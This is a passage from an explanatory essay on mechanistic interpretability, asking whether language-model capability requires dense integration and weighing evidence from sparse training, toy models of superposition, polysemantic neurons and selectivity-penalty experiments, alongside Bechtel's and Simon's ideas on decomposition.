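# Does capability require dense integration? Evidence from neural networks trained to be sparse

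## What integration means and why sparse training bears on it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them in small steps until the program does its task well. For a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, the basic task is to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) in a text. The people who build such a model know how it was trained but not what it learned. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to find the parts inside a trained network and work out what each of them does.

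The obvious parts of an ordinary language model are its single units, but most of them respond to several unrelated things, and most behaviours seem to draw on units spread over much of the network. Perhaps such a network is too integrated for anyone to take apart, even in principle, or perhaps it has distinct parts that training packed together because nothing discouraged it. To look for evidence, some researchers have trained networks to be sparse, which roughly means forcing most of their activity or connections to zero. They then check how much capability the networks lose and whether their parts become easier to tell apart.

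### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe a transformer as a set of components that all read from and write to one shared channel, the residual stream. The network turns every token of its input into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. If $h_\ell$ stands for the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

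$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The stream at the top is therefore a plain sum: the input vectors plus whatever each component added on the way.

$\mathrm{Attn}$ is the attention module, which moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several parallel attention heads. A head computes a "query" at one position and "keys" at the positions it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head copies from the key's position to the query's.

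$\mathrm{MLP}$ stands for multi-layer perceptron. This half of the layer works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned constants. $W_1$ expands the vector into a much longer list. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ then transforms each number in that list, for instance by replacing negative numbers with zero, and $W_2$ shrinks the list back to the width of the stream. Each entry in the long middle list is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. A neuron's row of $W_1$ determines what it responds to, and its column of $W_2$ determines what it adds to the stream when active.

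Neurons look like the natural parts of the network, and there is a mathematical reason to hope that they are. Because $\sigma$ acts on one neuron at a time, a single neuron has a special status that a mixture of neurons lacks. The individual numbers in the residual stream have no such status. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that where a vector sits between purely linear operations, one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the next table of weights, and get exactly the same output. So we shouldn't expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything, though it is at least plausible that a single neuron does.

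### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

If a neuron has a meaning, that meaning is usually taken to be a feature, a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "inside a quotation". Barez and colleagues recount how researchers in the mid-2010s examined the neurons of an older type of language network by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of the line. A neuron that responds to only one feature is called monosemantic.

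A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They acknowledge that these might share something humans don't notice, but find it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped separate features together. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition to their definition: changing the neuron's activation must affect the model's behaviour for both concepts. Without this condition, a neuron might count as polysemantic even if nothing later in the network depended on its responses.

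The leading explanation for polysemanticity is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations. A space can have only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a space with many dimensions can have far more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlaps rarely matter if any one text contains only a few of the features. They do cause some interference, in which one feature registers faintly as another, and toy models make it possible to calculate how much. Elhage and colleagues, who favour the hypothesis, describe a small network with superposition as approximately simulating a larger and sparser one. But they conceded in 2022 that very little was known about why polysemanticity occurs, and Barez and colleagues list superposition among the field's assumptions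 that nobody has rigorously proven.

Explaining a behaviour requires a larger unit than a single neuron. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads, in different layers, that together continue a repeated pattern. If "Ms Okafor" occurred earlier and the text has just reached "Ms" again, the pair raises the probability of "Okafor". Researchers check such claims by ablation, which means replacing a unit's activation with zero, or with its average, to see what depends on it. One test is whether the circuit still produces the behaviour when everything else is ablated. Faithfulness, the degree to which the circuit computes the behaviour in the same way as the whole model, is a more demanding standard, because different mechanisms can produce the same result.

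### Integration and near-decomposability

Long before language models existed, biologists argued about whether one can assign functions to parts of a system, and the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson drew a useful vocabulary from those arguments. *Discovering Complexity* (1993), their study of cases from biochemistry, genetics and neuroscience, concerns two research strategies. Decomposition splits what a system does into smaller tasks, and localization finds the components that carry them out. Bechtel's *Dynamics and Decomposition* (1997) describes the path that such research commonly takes.

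Scientists often begin with simple localization, also called direct localization, which assigns a whole activity to a single part. In 1861, for example, Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to an area in the frontal cortex. Such a claim explains little even when it is right. As Ylikoski remarks in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, it identifies what produces the effect but not how, so the same question now applies to the part.

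Complex localization divides an activity among several parts with distinct sub-tasks, as Carl Wernicke did for language in 1874. Ylikoski notes that the components responsible for an activity may be scattered, and that one component can contribute to several activities if they use the same sub-task. In a neural network, a neuron that takes part in twenty behaviours may therefore still do one job. A polysemantic neuron is a harder case, because the things it responds to have no evident job in common.

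Bechtel and Richardson call a system integrated when its parts also feed back on one another, so that each can modulate what the others do. Their example is fermentation, which chemists attributed first to a single agent, zymase, then to a linear chain of reactions, and finally to an integrated system. Bechtel also cites a 1991 model of the macaque visual system by Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen, which has 32 brain regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of all those possible. Although the regions are heavily interconnected, some process colour and others process shape or movement. Bechtel holds that the components of an integrated system "still carry out specific tasks", and he requires only enough of what he calls first-order independence for one to say what each component does.

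In a part titled "Emergent Mechanism", the book considers a more radical kind of explanation, one that appeals to "interactions between simple components, rather than assigning functions to individual components", according to the description on the bookseller AbeBooks's site. The chapter on interconnected networks in that part opens with a section called "Dispensing with Modules". Connectionist networks, the ancestors of today's language models, are natural candidates for this kind of explanation because they are made of many simple units with dense connections between them.

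Yet Bechtel did not think that connectionist networks had to be holistic. In 1997 he pointed to an experiment by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto, who had trained three separate networks together with a fourth that decided which of the three should respond to each input. The system had to report either where a letter was or which letter it was. During training, a network without hidden units (the equivalent of the middle neurons in an MLP) learned to do the location task, and one with hidden units learned to do the identity task. The designers hadn't specified this division, but they had built the three networks separately. The experiment therefore shows that learning can assign tasks to existing compartments, but not that it would create compartments in a network without them.

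Bechtel also discusses double dissociations, the classic evidence from brain damage in which one injury impairs ability A but spares B, and another does the reverse. Single connectionist networks can produce this pattern too, and he accepts that it cannot by itself establish two wholly separate pathways. He attributes the pattern to different regions of the network doing different work. Similarly, if ablating part of a language model harms one ability more than another, that is good evidence that the part matters more for the first ability, but weaker evidence that it works alone.

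The dispute about language models concerns a stronger kind of integration than Bechtel and Richardson's. From here on, "integrated system" means a system whose parts depend on one another so heavily that no part has a function of its own. The macaque visual system, as Felleman and Van Essen describe it, would not qualify, and researchers disagree about whether anything in biology does. *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* (Cambridge University Press, published online 2022) argues that neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both localization and decomposition. *Getting over Atomism* objects to what it calls "holist inferences", which start from the premise that parts interact and depend on context and conclude that functional decomposition fails.

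Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, supplied the standard term for the middle ground between full separation and full integration in "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962). A system is nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between its parts. In a table of how strongly each element affects each other one, with the elements sorted into their groups, such a system has blocks of large numbers along the diagonal and small numbers everywhere else. If those small numbers were all zero, the system would be fully decomposable. *Modularity, near-decomposability and interdependence* stresses that, unlike strictly modular systems, Simon's systems always keep some interdependence, whatever the designer does. Simon's illustration was heat in a building. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms,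 so for a short while one can study each room as though the others did not exist.

Simon also used a parable about two watchmakers to argue that such systems should be common. Tempus assembles each watch in one go and loses all his work on it if he is interrupted. Hora builds small stable sub-assemblies first, so she loses only the one she is working on. Suppose a watch has a thousand parts and there is a 1% risk of interruption with each part added. Tempus then finishes a watch about 43 times in a million attempts ($0.99^{1000}$), while Hora finishes a ten-part sub-assembly nine times out of ten. *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) states the general claim that complex things often form from the bottom up, with the strongest interactions first, and that forming this way leaves them nearly decomposable.

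It is not clear that the parable applies to neural networks. Training adjusts all the weights at once rather than assembling a network from stable pieces, and a half-trained network does not fall apart when training is interrupted. So Simon's argument gives no strong reason to expect near-decomposability in a language model, and no reason to rule it out. Ylikoski, writing about the brain, thinks that abstract argument cannot settle such questions and that the only way to find out is to attempt the explanations and see whether they keep failing.

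### Three candidate answers

Suppose that ordinary language models really do look integrated, at least when one examines them neuron by neuron. Why might that be?

One answer is that capability requires integration. On this view, clever behaviour comes from a mass of interactions that no division into parts could reproduce, so a network made of separable parts would be less capable, however large it grew. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* comes close to this view. It groups AI models with other complex systems, made up of "countless weak nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components", and holds that more complex systems are both more powerful and more opaque. Strictly, that claim is only that power and opacity have gone together so far, while the stronger view adds that a system could not have one without the other.

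Another possibility is that integration lets a network of fixed size represent more features than it has neurons. The features share neurons, even though this causes interference. This interprets the superposition hypothesis as a claim about limited capacity. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) takes this view, arguing that training pressure favors representing more features than a network has dedicated neurons for. If so, the task itself doesn't require sharing, and a network with enough neurons could keep its features separate and perform just as well.

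Integration may also be a by-product, either of training or of the units researchers chose to examine. Training rewards accurate prediction whether or not the network is tidy, so it may produce a tangled arrangement even when a tidier one would predict equally well. Or the network may only look tangled because researchers describe it in units that don't match its functional parts. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), neurons, parameters and attention heads often fail to map cleanly onto functional roles, and how best to divide up a network is still an open problem.

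Bechtel's discussion of the steam-engine governor shows how a choice of units can mislead. In James Watt's device, a faster flywheel swings a pair of arms outwards, and a linkage from the arms closes the steam valve. The philosopher Tim van Gelder had offered the governor as a machine without separable operations, since nothing in it corresponds to the steps of a program that would measure the speed, compare it with a target and adjust the valve. Bechtel replied that the flywheel, the arms and the valve plainly do different jobs, though not the ones somebody would have written down beforehand. Ylikoski similarly advises brain researchers that when a localization fails, they should first suspect that the decomposition was wrong or did not go far enough.

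To bring evidence to bear on these answers, researchers can change how separate the parts are and watch what happens to capability. Sparse training is a way of doing that, and it takes two main forms. Activation sparsity means that only a few neurons are active on any one input, though different inputs may activate different ones. Weight sparsity means that most connections are exactly zero on every input, so that most pairs of units have no direct line between them. The usual measure is L0, the number of nonzero entries: a table of a million weights with all but a thousand at zero has an L0 of one thousand. An ordinary network, with no such constraint on its weights or activations, is a dense model. Capability in these experiments usually means loss, the model's average prediction error on text, and lower is better. (In the standard version, the error on each token is the negative logarithm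 of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.)

Sparsity makes a fair test partly because it specifies so little about what the parts should be. Barez and colleagues contrast structural constraints such as sparsity with semantic ones, which force a network to work through a list of concepts that humans chose in advance. If a network does badly under a semantic constraint, the only problem may be a poor list. A sparse network has to learn its own division of labour, if one exists.

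The three answers imply different results for a sparse model trained on the same text as a dense one. If capability needs integration, loss should get worse as the parts become more separate, and making the sparse model bigger should not close the gap. If integration only saves resources, a sparse model should do worse than a dense one of equal size but catch up when given more neurons or connections. The number added would measure how much the dense model saves by sharing. If integration is a by-product of training, a sparse model should do about as well at the same size. If it comes from the choice of units, the dense model itself should separate into parts when described in better units. Results may not all fit one answer, since grammar might separate with little added size while another capability might not. A gap in loss can also reflect training methods that suit dense networks better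 than sparse ones, so a gap alone does not show that capability needs integration.

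## Toy models in which the price of separate features can be computed

Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, so nobody can say directly how much keeping them separate would raise its loss. In a toy model, researchers define the features themselves, so they can compare the loss of a network whose features share dimensions with the loss of one whose features don't. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the toy model that most later work starts from.

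### Storing features in too few dimensions

The input is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. A feature that is absent has the value zero, and one that is present has a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze this list $x$ into a hidden vector $h$ of only $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

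Column $i$ of the table $W$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$ in the hidden vector. The same table, transposed, reads the features back out. The constants $b$, called biases, shift each output up or down, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for the importance of each feature:

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

Without the ReLU, storing more than $m$ features would never reduce the loss, because each extra feature would overlap with others and the resulting errors would increase the loss at least as much as leaving it out. The linear version therefore keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU makes some overlaps harmless. If two features' directions point away from each other, the presence of one pushes the other's output below zero, and the ReLU resets it to zero. A slightly negative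 bias can remove small positive errors as well. Most of the remaining error occurs when overlapping features are present together, which seldom happens if each is rare.

A feature can therefore get its own dimension, share dimensions with others, or drop out. Elhage and colleagues show all three outcomes in a model with two hidden dimensions and five features of different importance. When every feature is always present, the two most important each get a dimension and the other three drop out. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the four most important form two pairs, and each pair shares a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, the model represents all five features, and their directions form a pentagon.

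The changes between these arrangements are abrupt. With 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, the average space per stored feature tended to stick at one dimension or at half a dimension as the features became rarer. Doubling the number of hidden dimensions doubled the number of features stored. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) sets limits on such fractions. No feature can use more than one dimension, and the fractions cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions available. In the paper's model, many features get either a full dimension or nothing, depending on their importance. A later analysis of equally important features, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), distinguishes partial representation, in which features overlap and some are still lost, from full representation, in which the network stores all of them.

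It also matters which features share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in a set always occurred together. The network learned almost perpendicular directions for the features within each set, but the directions of one set overlapped with those of the other. If language models do something similar, the features active on any one kind of text may hardly interfere, even though the same neurons respond to unrelated features in other texts. The model would then look less integrated on a narrow range of inputs than on all of them.

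### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, which can be worked out by hand, has two equally important features and a single hidden dimension. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and its value is uniform on $[0,1]$ when present.

One possibility is to dedicate the dimension to the first feature, so that $W = [1, 0]$. The network then recovers the first feature exactly and can only guess the second. The best constant guess is the mean, $p/2$, and the expected squared error is the variance. Since the average of the square is $p/3$, the cost of dedicating is

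$$\frac{p}{3} - \left(\frac{p}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}.$$

The alternative is to pack both features in with opposite signs, $W = [1, -1]$, and no bias. The hidden number is $x_1 - x_2$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If at most one feature is present, both outputs are exactly right. Suppose both are present and $x_1$ is the larger. The first output is then $x_1 - x_2$, which is too low by $x_2$, and the second output is zero, which is also too low by $x_2$. The total error is twice the square of the smaller value. For two uniform values, the square of the smaller one averages

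$$\int_0^1 s^2 \cdot 2(1-s)\,ds = \frac{1}{6},$$

so the error averages $1/3$ when both are present. That happens with probability $p^2$, and the cost of packing is $p^2/3$.

Packing gives a lower loss than dedicating when $p^2/3 < p/3 - p^2/4$. Dividing by $p$ and collecting terms gives $7p/12 < 1/3$, or $p < 4/7$, which is about 0.57. At $p = 0.1$, the loss is 0.0308 with dedicating and 0.0033 with packing, about one-ninth as much. At $p = 1$, the loss is $1/12$, or 0.083, with dedicating and $1/3$ with packing, four times as much.

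In a third arrangement, the network stores the sum of the two features and outputs half of it for each. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, reports that Tom McGrath found this "confused feature" solution in a version of the model without biases, when both features are common and important. By the method used above, blending gives an error of $p/3 - p^2/4$, the same as dedicating with a bias. Without a bias, dedicating is worse, because the network has to output zero for the missing feature, which gives an error of $p/3$. A network can therefore merge two features even where packing them with opposite signs would be a bad choice.

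The threshold of 4/7 depends on the assumptions. Shi and colleagues work through a similar example in which each feature is either 0 or 1. Packing then gives an expected squared error of $2p^2$, and dedicating gives $p$ if the network outputs zero for the missing feature, so the two are equal at $p = 1/2$. If the network outputs the mean instead, the error from dedicating falls to $p - p^2$ and the threshold drops to $1/3$. In each case, packing has the lower error when features are rare enough. This result requires the nonlinear output, because a purely linear readout of the packed pair leaves half the variation in each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

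Adding a second hidden dimension gives each feature its own dimension and brings the loss to zero. Separating the features in this model requires only more width, as one would expect if integration only saves resources. But the model could hardly have shown anything different, because its features are independent by design and its only task is to copy them. It makes the capacity explanation precise but leaves open whether the useful properties of language can be separated as cleanly.

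### Polysemantic neurons where there is room to spare

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) tested whether polysemantic neurons disappear when a network has more neurons than features, as they should if a shortage of dimensions were their only cause. A fixed random matrix compressed 512 features, about eight of which were present at a time, into 64 numbers, and a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons had to recover the features. The researchers then presented each feature alone and classed a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response across all 512.

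Jermyn and colleagues then varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The trained networks had almost indistinguishable losses but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had nearly monosemantic neurons. The researchers noticed that the monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, so they started training with all the biases near −1. This steered the networks towards monosemantic solutions at every learning rate they tried. When the task was to compute absolute values instead, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss.

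This is good evidence that polysemanticity can be a by-product of training, since some training runs did not reach a monosemantic solution that existed at the same size and loss. However, the networks had a generous two neurons per feature, and even the most monosemantic ones kept around 64 highly polysemantic neurons, which together made a rough linear correction to the output. The pattern also no longer held once a typical input contained more features than the 64 numbers used to represent them. The extra neurons added computation, and Jermyn and colleagues' simple attempts to reduce it using sparsity raised the loss substantially.

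Features can also end up on the same neuron by chance, according to *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.). The weights are random at the start of training, so each feature aligns slightly better with one neuron than with the others. A penalty on total activation magnifies this small difference until a single neuron represents the feature. But two features may start out best aligned with the same neuron. With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,024 chance of starting out on the same neuron, so we should expect about 32 collisions. In roughly half of them, the two features have opposite signs and the ReLU keeps them from interfering, just as it does for the packed pair above, so training doesn't push them onto separate neurons.

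For $n$ features and $m$ neurons, this reasoning predicts about $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons, and experiments with 256 features and up to 4,096 neurons agreed well with the estimate. Doubling the number of neurons therefore only halves the expected number of polysemantic ones. By the same formula, a network with 256 features would need more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 for each feature, before the expected number fell below one. A weakness of these experiments is that no training input contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron did not raise the loss. If the features sometimes occurred together, sharing would raise the loss, and training might well undo many of the collisions.

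A neuron can look polysemantic even when no features overlap. Shi and colleagues describe two features in perpendicular directions, both at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Each neuron responds to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other. Rotating the axes separates them perfectly, so the apparent integration comes entirely from using neurons as the units of analysis.

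### Why the loss function matters

The toy models so far use squared error, but language models train on cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the next token. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Monosemanticity* that this loss can favour polysemantic neurons even when no features overlap.

Their example has four equally common features, A, B, C and D, exactly one of which is present at a time. Each predicts a different next token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. Without it, the network could do no better than give each of the four tokens a probability of ¼, for a loss of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

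If the neuron is monosemantic and fires only for A, the network predicts the next token with certainty a quarter of the time, and the loss is zero. The rest of the time it divides its probability among three tokens, and the loss is $\ln 3$. The average is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always divides its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The polysemantic neuron does better because it splits the possibilities evenly and so carries more information.

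Squared error gives a different result. If one measures the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, the monosemantic neuron has an error of zero in a quarter of cases and

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + 2\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

in the others, which averages ½. The polysemantic neuron has an error of $\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$, also ½, every time. The two tie, in line with the remark by Bricken and colleagues that squared error may not distinguish such solutions. So the equal losses that Jermyn and colleagues found may not carry over to language models.

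Bricken and colleagues also tried enforcing activation sparsity in practice, to the point where only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because a feature can no longer be a combination of several neurons, but individual neurons were still polysemantic. They had expected that monosemantic models would be possible but perform much worse. They concluded instead that architectural changes could not make a language model fully monosemantic.

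That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. If the toy network has three neurons, one each for A, B and C, and represents D by leaving all three inactive, the loss is zero and every neuron is monosemantic. The example is still about scarcity, but of neurons rather than perpendicular directions. It shows that activation sparsity alone doesn't stop training from favoring shared neurons, and that a language model will probably have some polysemantic neurons as long as it has fewer neurons than useful features. It gives no reason to think that the shared neuron does something a larger set of separate neurons could not.

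### Computing with packed features

Language models largely compute new features from old ones, so copying features is a poor model of what they do. Even reading packed features requires enough width. Shi and colleagues report a result by Garg and colleagues that, for one linear step to read any combination of $k$ active features out of $d$ possible ones, a layer's width must grow nearly with the square of $k$ but only with the logarithm of $d$. A layer can therefore store a very large number of features with relatively little width, as long as few of them are active at once.

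*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni and colleagues, 2024) studies computation on true-or-false features that are already packed into overlapping directions. The task is to compute the AND of every pair of features, such as "the text is French and inside a quotation", in a single layer. A thousand features make 499,500 pairs. Hänni and colleagues construct a network that computes many more of these new features than it has neurons and leaves the results packed too, ready for another layer. They prove that such networks exist, provided that few features are true at once, but not that training finds them. They also show that randomly initialised networks are likely to behave like the construction, which makes it more plausible that something similar occurs in practice.

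Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, were the first to establish a limit on how far this can go. They consider a family of tasks, each of which specifies which inputs to combine for each of $d'$ outputs. Different tasks need different weights, so the weights must hold enough bits to distinguish all the tasks. As Shi and colleagues state the result, a network of fixed depth with $m$ neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ outputs if it must be able to handle every task in the family. Storing the outputs takes only about $\log d'$ dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, a million outputs need about 20 dimensions to store and a few thousand neurons to compute.

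A network with one neuron per output would need a million neurons, hundreds of times more than the packed minimum. But the gap closes when we count connections instead. If each neuron computes the AND of two separate inputs, it needs two incoming connections and one outgoing one, so the network needs three million in total. A densely connected layer with a few thousand neurons has around ten million. These counts are too rough to show which network is smaller, but they suggest that separating features may require many more neurons without adding many nonzero weights.

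Both theoretical constructions are sparse, and both have error bounds that hold only as the network grows very large. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trains a network on a small version of the pairwise-AND problem. The network has few neurons but plenty of parameters, so it is far from the theoretical limits, and it learns dense circuits. Training can therefore produce a dense solution to a problem that has sparse ones in principle. At that size, though, the sparse constructions might not work any better.

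### Packing and the benefits of scale

Packing might also help explain why larger language models predict better. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) adapted the toy model of Elhage and colleagues so that some features are much more frequent than others. They controlled the amount of packing through weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks the weights a little at every step. Strong decay left only the most frequent features in the hidden vector. A reversed version, which pushed every feature's direction towards a length of one, made the network store nearly all the features in overlapping directions.

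With little packing, the loss came mostly from features the network did not represent, so it depended on how quickly feature frequencies declined. With strong packing, the loss came from overlaps. The typical squared overlap between many directions in $m$ dimensions is about $1/m$, and the loss fell at that rate for a wide range of frequency patterns. Reducing the loss can therefore take much more width without packing. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{1.2}$ and the supply of features is practically unlimited. In the ideal case without packing, the loss is proportional to $m^{-0.2}$, so halving it takes 32 times the width, compared with twice the width under strong packing.

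Liu and colleagues compared this with four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and examined the table that turns the final hidden vector into a score for every token. The squared overlaps in that table fell roughly as $1/m$. They found that the part of the loss that depends on size fell as $1/m^{0.91}$, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent.

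The match is suggestive, but the test covers only a small part of the network. A model with about fifty thousand tokens and a few thousand dimensions must have overlapping vectors in its output table, whether or not its neurons are polysemantic. The larger models were also deeper, and Liu and colleagues argue only informally that errors from the intermediate layers should shrink at a similar rate. They also cite a rival toy model that produces a $1/m$ law without superposition, by averaging over redundant parameters with independent noise. They think this model applies mainly to networks with spare capacity. Shi and colleagues accept the empirical connection but consider its mechanism still unproven.

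## Rewarding and penalising selective neurons

Training can also push neurons in real networks towards or away from responding to one kind of thing. The most direct method is to add a term to the loss that rewards or penalises selective neurons. Researchers can then compare the accuracy of the trained networks. The cleanest experiment of this kind, from 2020, used image classifiers. Later attempts with language models have produced opposite recommendations, largely because researchers measured different things and called them all monosemanticity.

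### Class selectivity in image classifiers

Before 2020, researchers mostly judged the importance of selective neurons by ablating them, and their results conflicted. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out two weaknesses of the method. Removing a neuron from a trained network shows how much that network relies on it, but not whether the network had to learn such a neuron. And if several neurons perform the same function, removing one has little effect even when the function is essential.

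They therefore changed the training instead. Their networks were convolutional, which means that each unit looks for the same small pattern at every position in an image. They averaged a unit's activation over all positions, and then over all images of each class, such as "cat" or "truck". The class-selectivity index compares the class with the highest average, $\mu_{\max}$, with the mean for all the other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

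$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max} + \epsilon}.$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer, which has to be class-selective. They added the result to the usual classification loss:

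$$L = L_{\text{classification}} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}.$$

Since training minimises $L$, a positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative $\alpha$ penalises it.

Penalising selectivity helped most in ResNet18, a standard image network, on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Without the extra term, the average selectivity index was 0.35 and the network classified 51.6% of test images correctly. At $\alpha = -1$ the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At $\alpha = -3$ the index was 0.12 and accuracy returned to about its original level. Accuracy fell further as the penalty grew stronger.

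Two other networks were trained on CIFAR10, which has only ten classes. In ResNet20, Leavitt and Morcos could cut the average index by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss in accuracy of around 2%. A network modelled on VGG16 lost about 1% in accuracy when its index fell by a factor of ten.

Rewarding selectivity did much more damage. ResNet18's accuracy dropped significantly at the smallest positive $\alpha$ tested and reached about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. The other networks also got worse.

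A network might satisfy the penalty merely by spreading the same selectivity over combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this with a comparison that ignores rotations and shifts of the activations, and the penalised networks still differed more from ordinary networks than from each other. They also searched for the most selective combination of units. Its selectivity generally fell as the penalty grew, but it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. In those layers, class information apparently remained available in particular combinations of units, even though single units no longer showed it.

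A network can also lower the index without changing anything useful, by adding a constant to a unit's activation. A unit that averages 1 for cats and 0 for everything else scores 1. Adding 10 to its activation on every image raises the averages to 11 and 10 and lowers the score to 1/21, or about 0.05, but the next layer can subtract the 10 again. The comparison with ordinary networks shows that the penalised ones did more than this, but not how much of the fall in the index came from such shifts.

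### A neuron for fur

Class selectivity differs from monosemanticity, and a polysemantic neuron can have a higher selectivity index than a monosemantic one. Suppose that a neuron responds to fur, with an average activation of 1 for CIFAR10's cats, dogs, deer and horses and 0 for the other six classes. It has one clear meaning, but its highest class average is 1 and the mean of the other nine is 3/9, so its index is 0.5. A neuron with an average activation of 1 for cats and trucks and 0 for everything else has two unrelated meanings, but the mean of its other nine averages is only 1/9, so its index is 0.8. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge a related limitation, that a unit with some information about many classes gets a low score.

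This matters most for the networks in which they rewarded selectivity. The reward pushes a neuron that detects fur to respond only to cats or only to dogs. If it responds only to cats, the network needs another neuron to detect the fur of dogs, and so on for every property that several classes share. We should expect that to hurt accuracy even if the network consists entirely of separable parts, because reusing a part is one of the main advantages of having parts. Restricting the extra term to the last three layers gave qualitatively similar results, so the harm doesn't come only from the early layers, where units detect edges and colours common to every class. Properties like fur are presumably still useful in the last three layers.

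The networks also stayed the same size. Even if the reward had made the neurons monosemantic, accuracy could have dropped because there were too few of them, and Leavitt and Morcos did not report whether a wider network would have regained the lost accuracy. The experiment therefore gives almost no support to the claim that capability requires integration.

The networks with very low selectivity are more informative. With an average index near 0.01, few neurons could be selective for even a simple property such as fur, let alone a class such as cats. These networks probably spread simple properties over many units, although constant shifts in activation may instead have masked the selectivity, and they still classified well. This is fair evidence that small image classifiers can work without units that represent recognisable things, but it doesn't show that a distributed arrangement is necessary.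 Leavitt and Morcos limit their findings to convolutional networks that classify images.

### Penalising monosemantic neurons

Language model researchers have studied the same question using a newer term for selective neurons, "monosemantic". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, finds the literature divided over whether training should encourage or inhibit monosemantic neurons and describes the question as unsettled.

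Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) argue for inhibiting monosemantic neurons in *Learning from Emergence*. They suggest that large models perform better partly because they have fewer of these neurons, and compare a small network to a schoolchild who memorises answers and a large one to an adult who can work them out. Their initial evidence came from switching off a neuron that responded to French in models from Pythia, a family of open language models. This raised the loss on French text more in a model with 70 million parameters than in one with 6.9 billion. But the larger model may have several neurons for French, any of which can compensate for the missing one. Monosemantic neurons would then be more common in the larger model. Leavitt and Morcos had described this problem with ablation.

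To find monosemantic neurons during training, Wang and colleagues used a score that needs no list of features:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2}.$$

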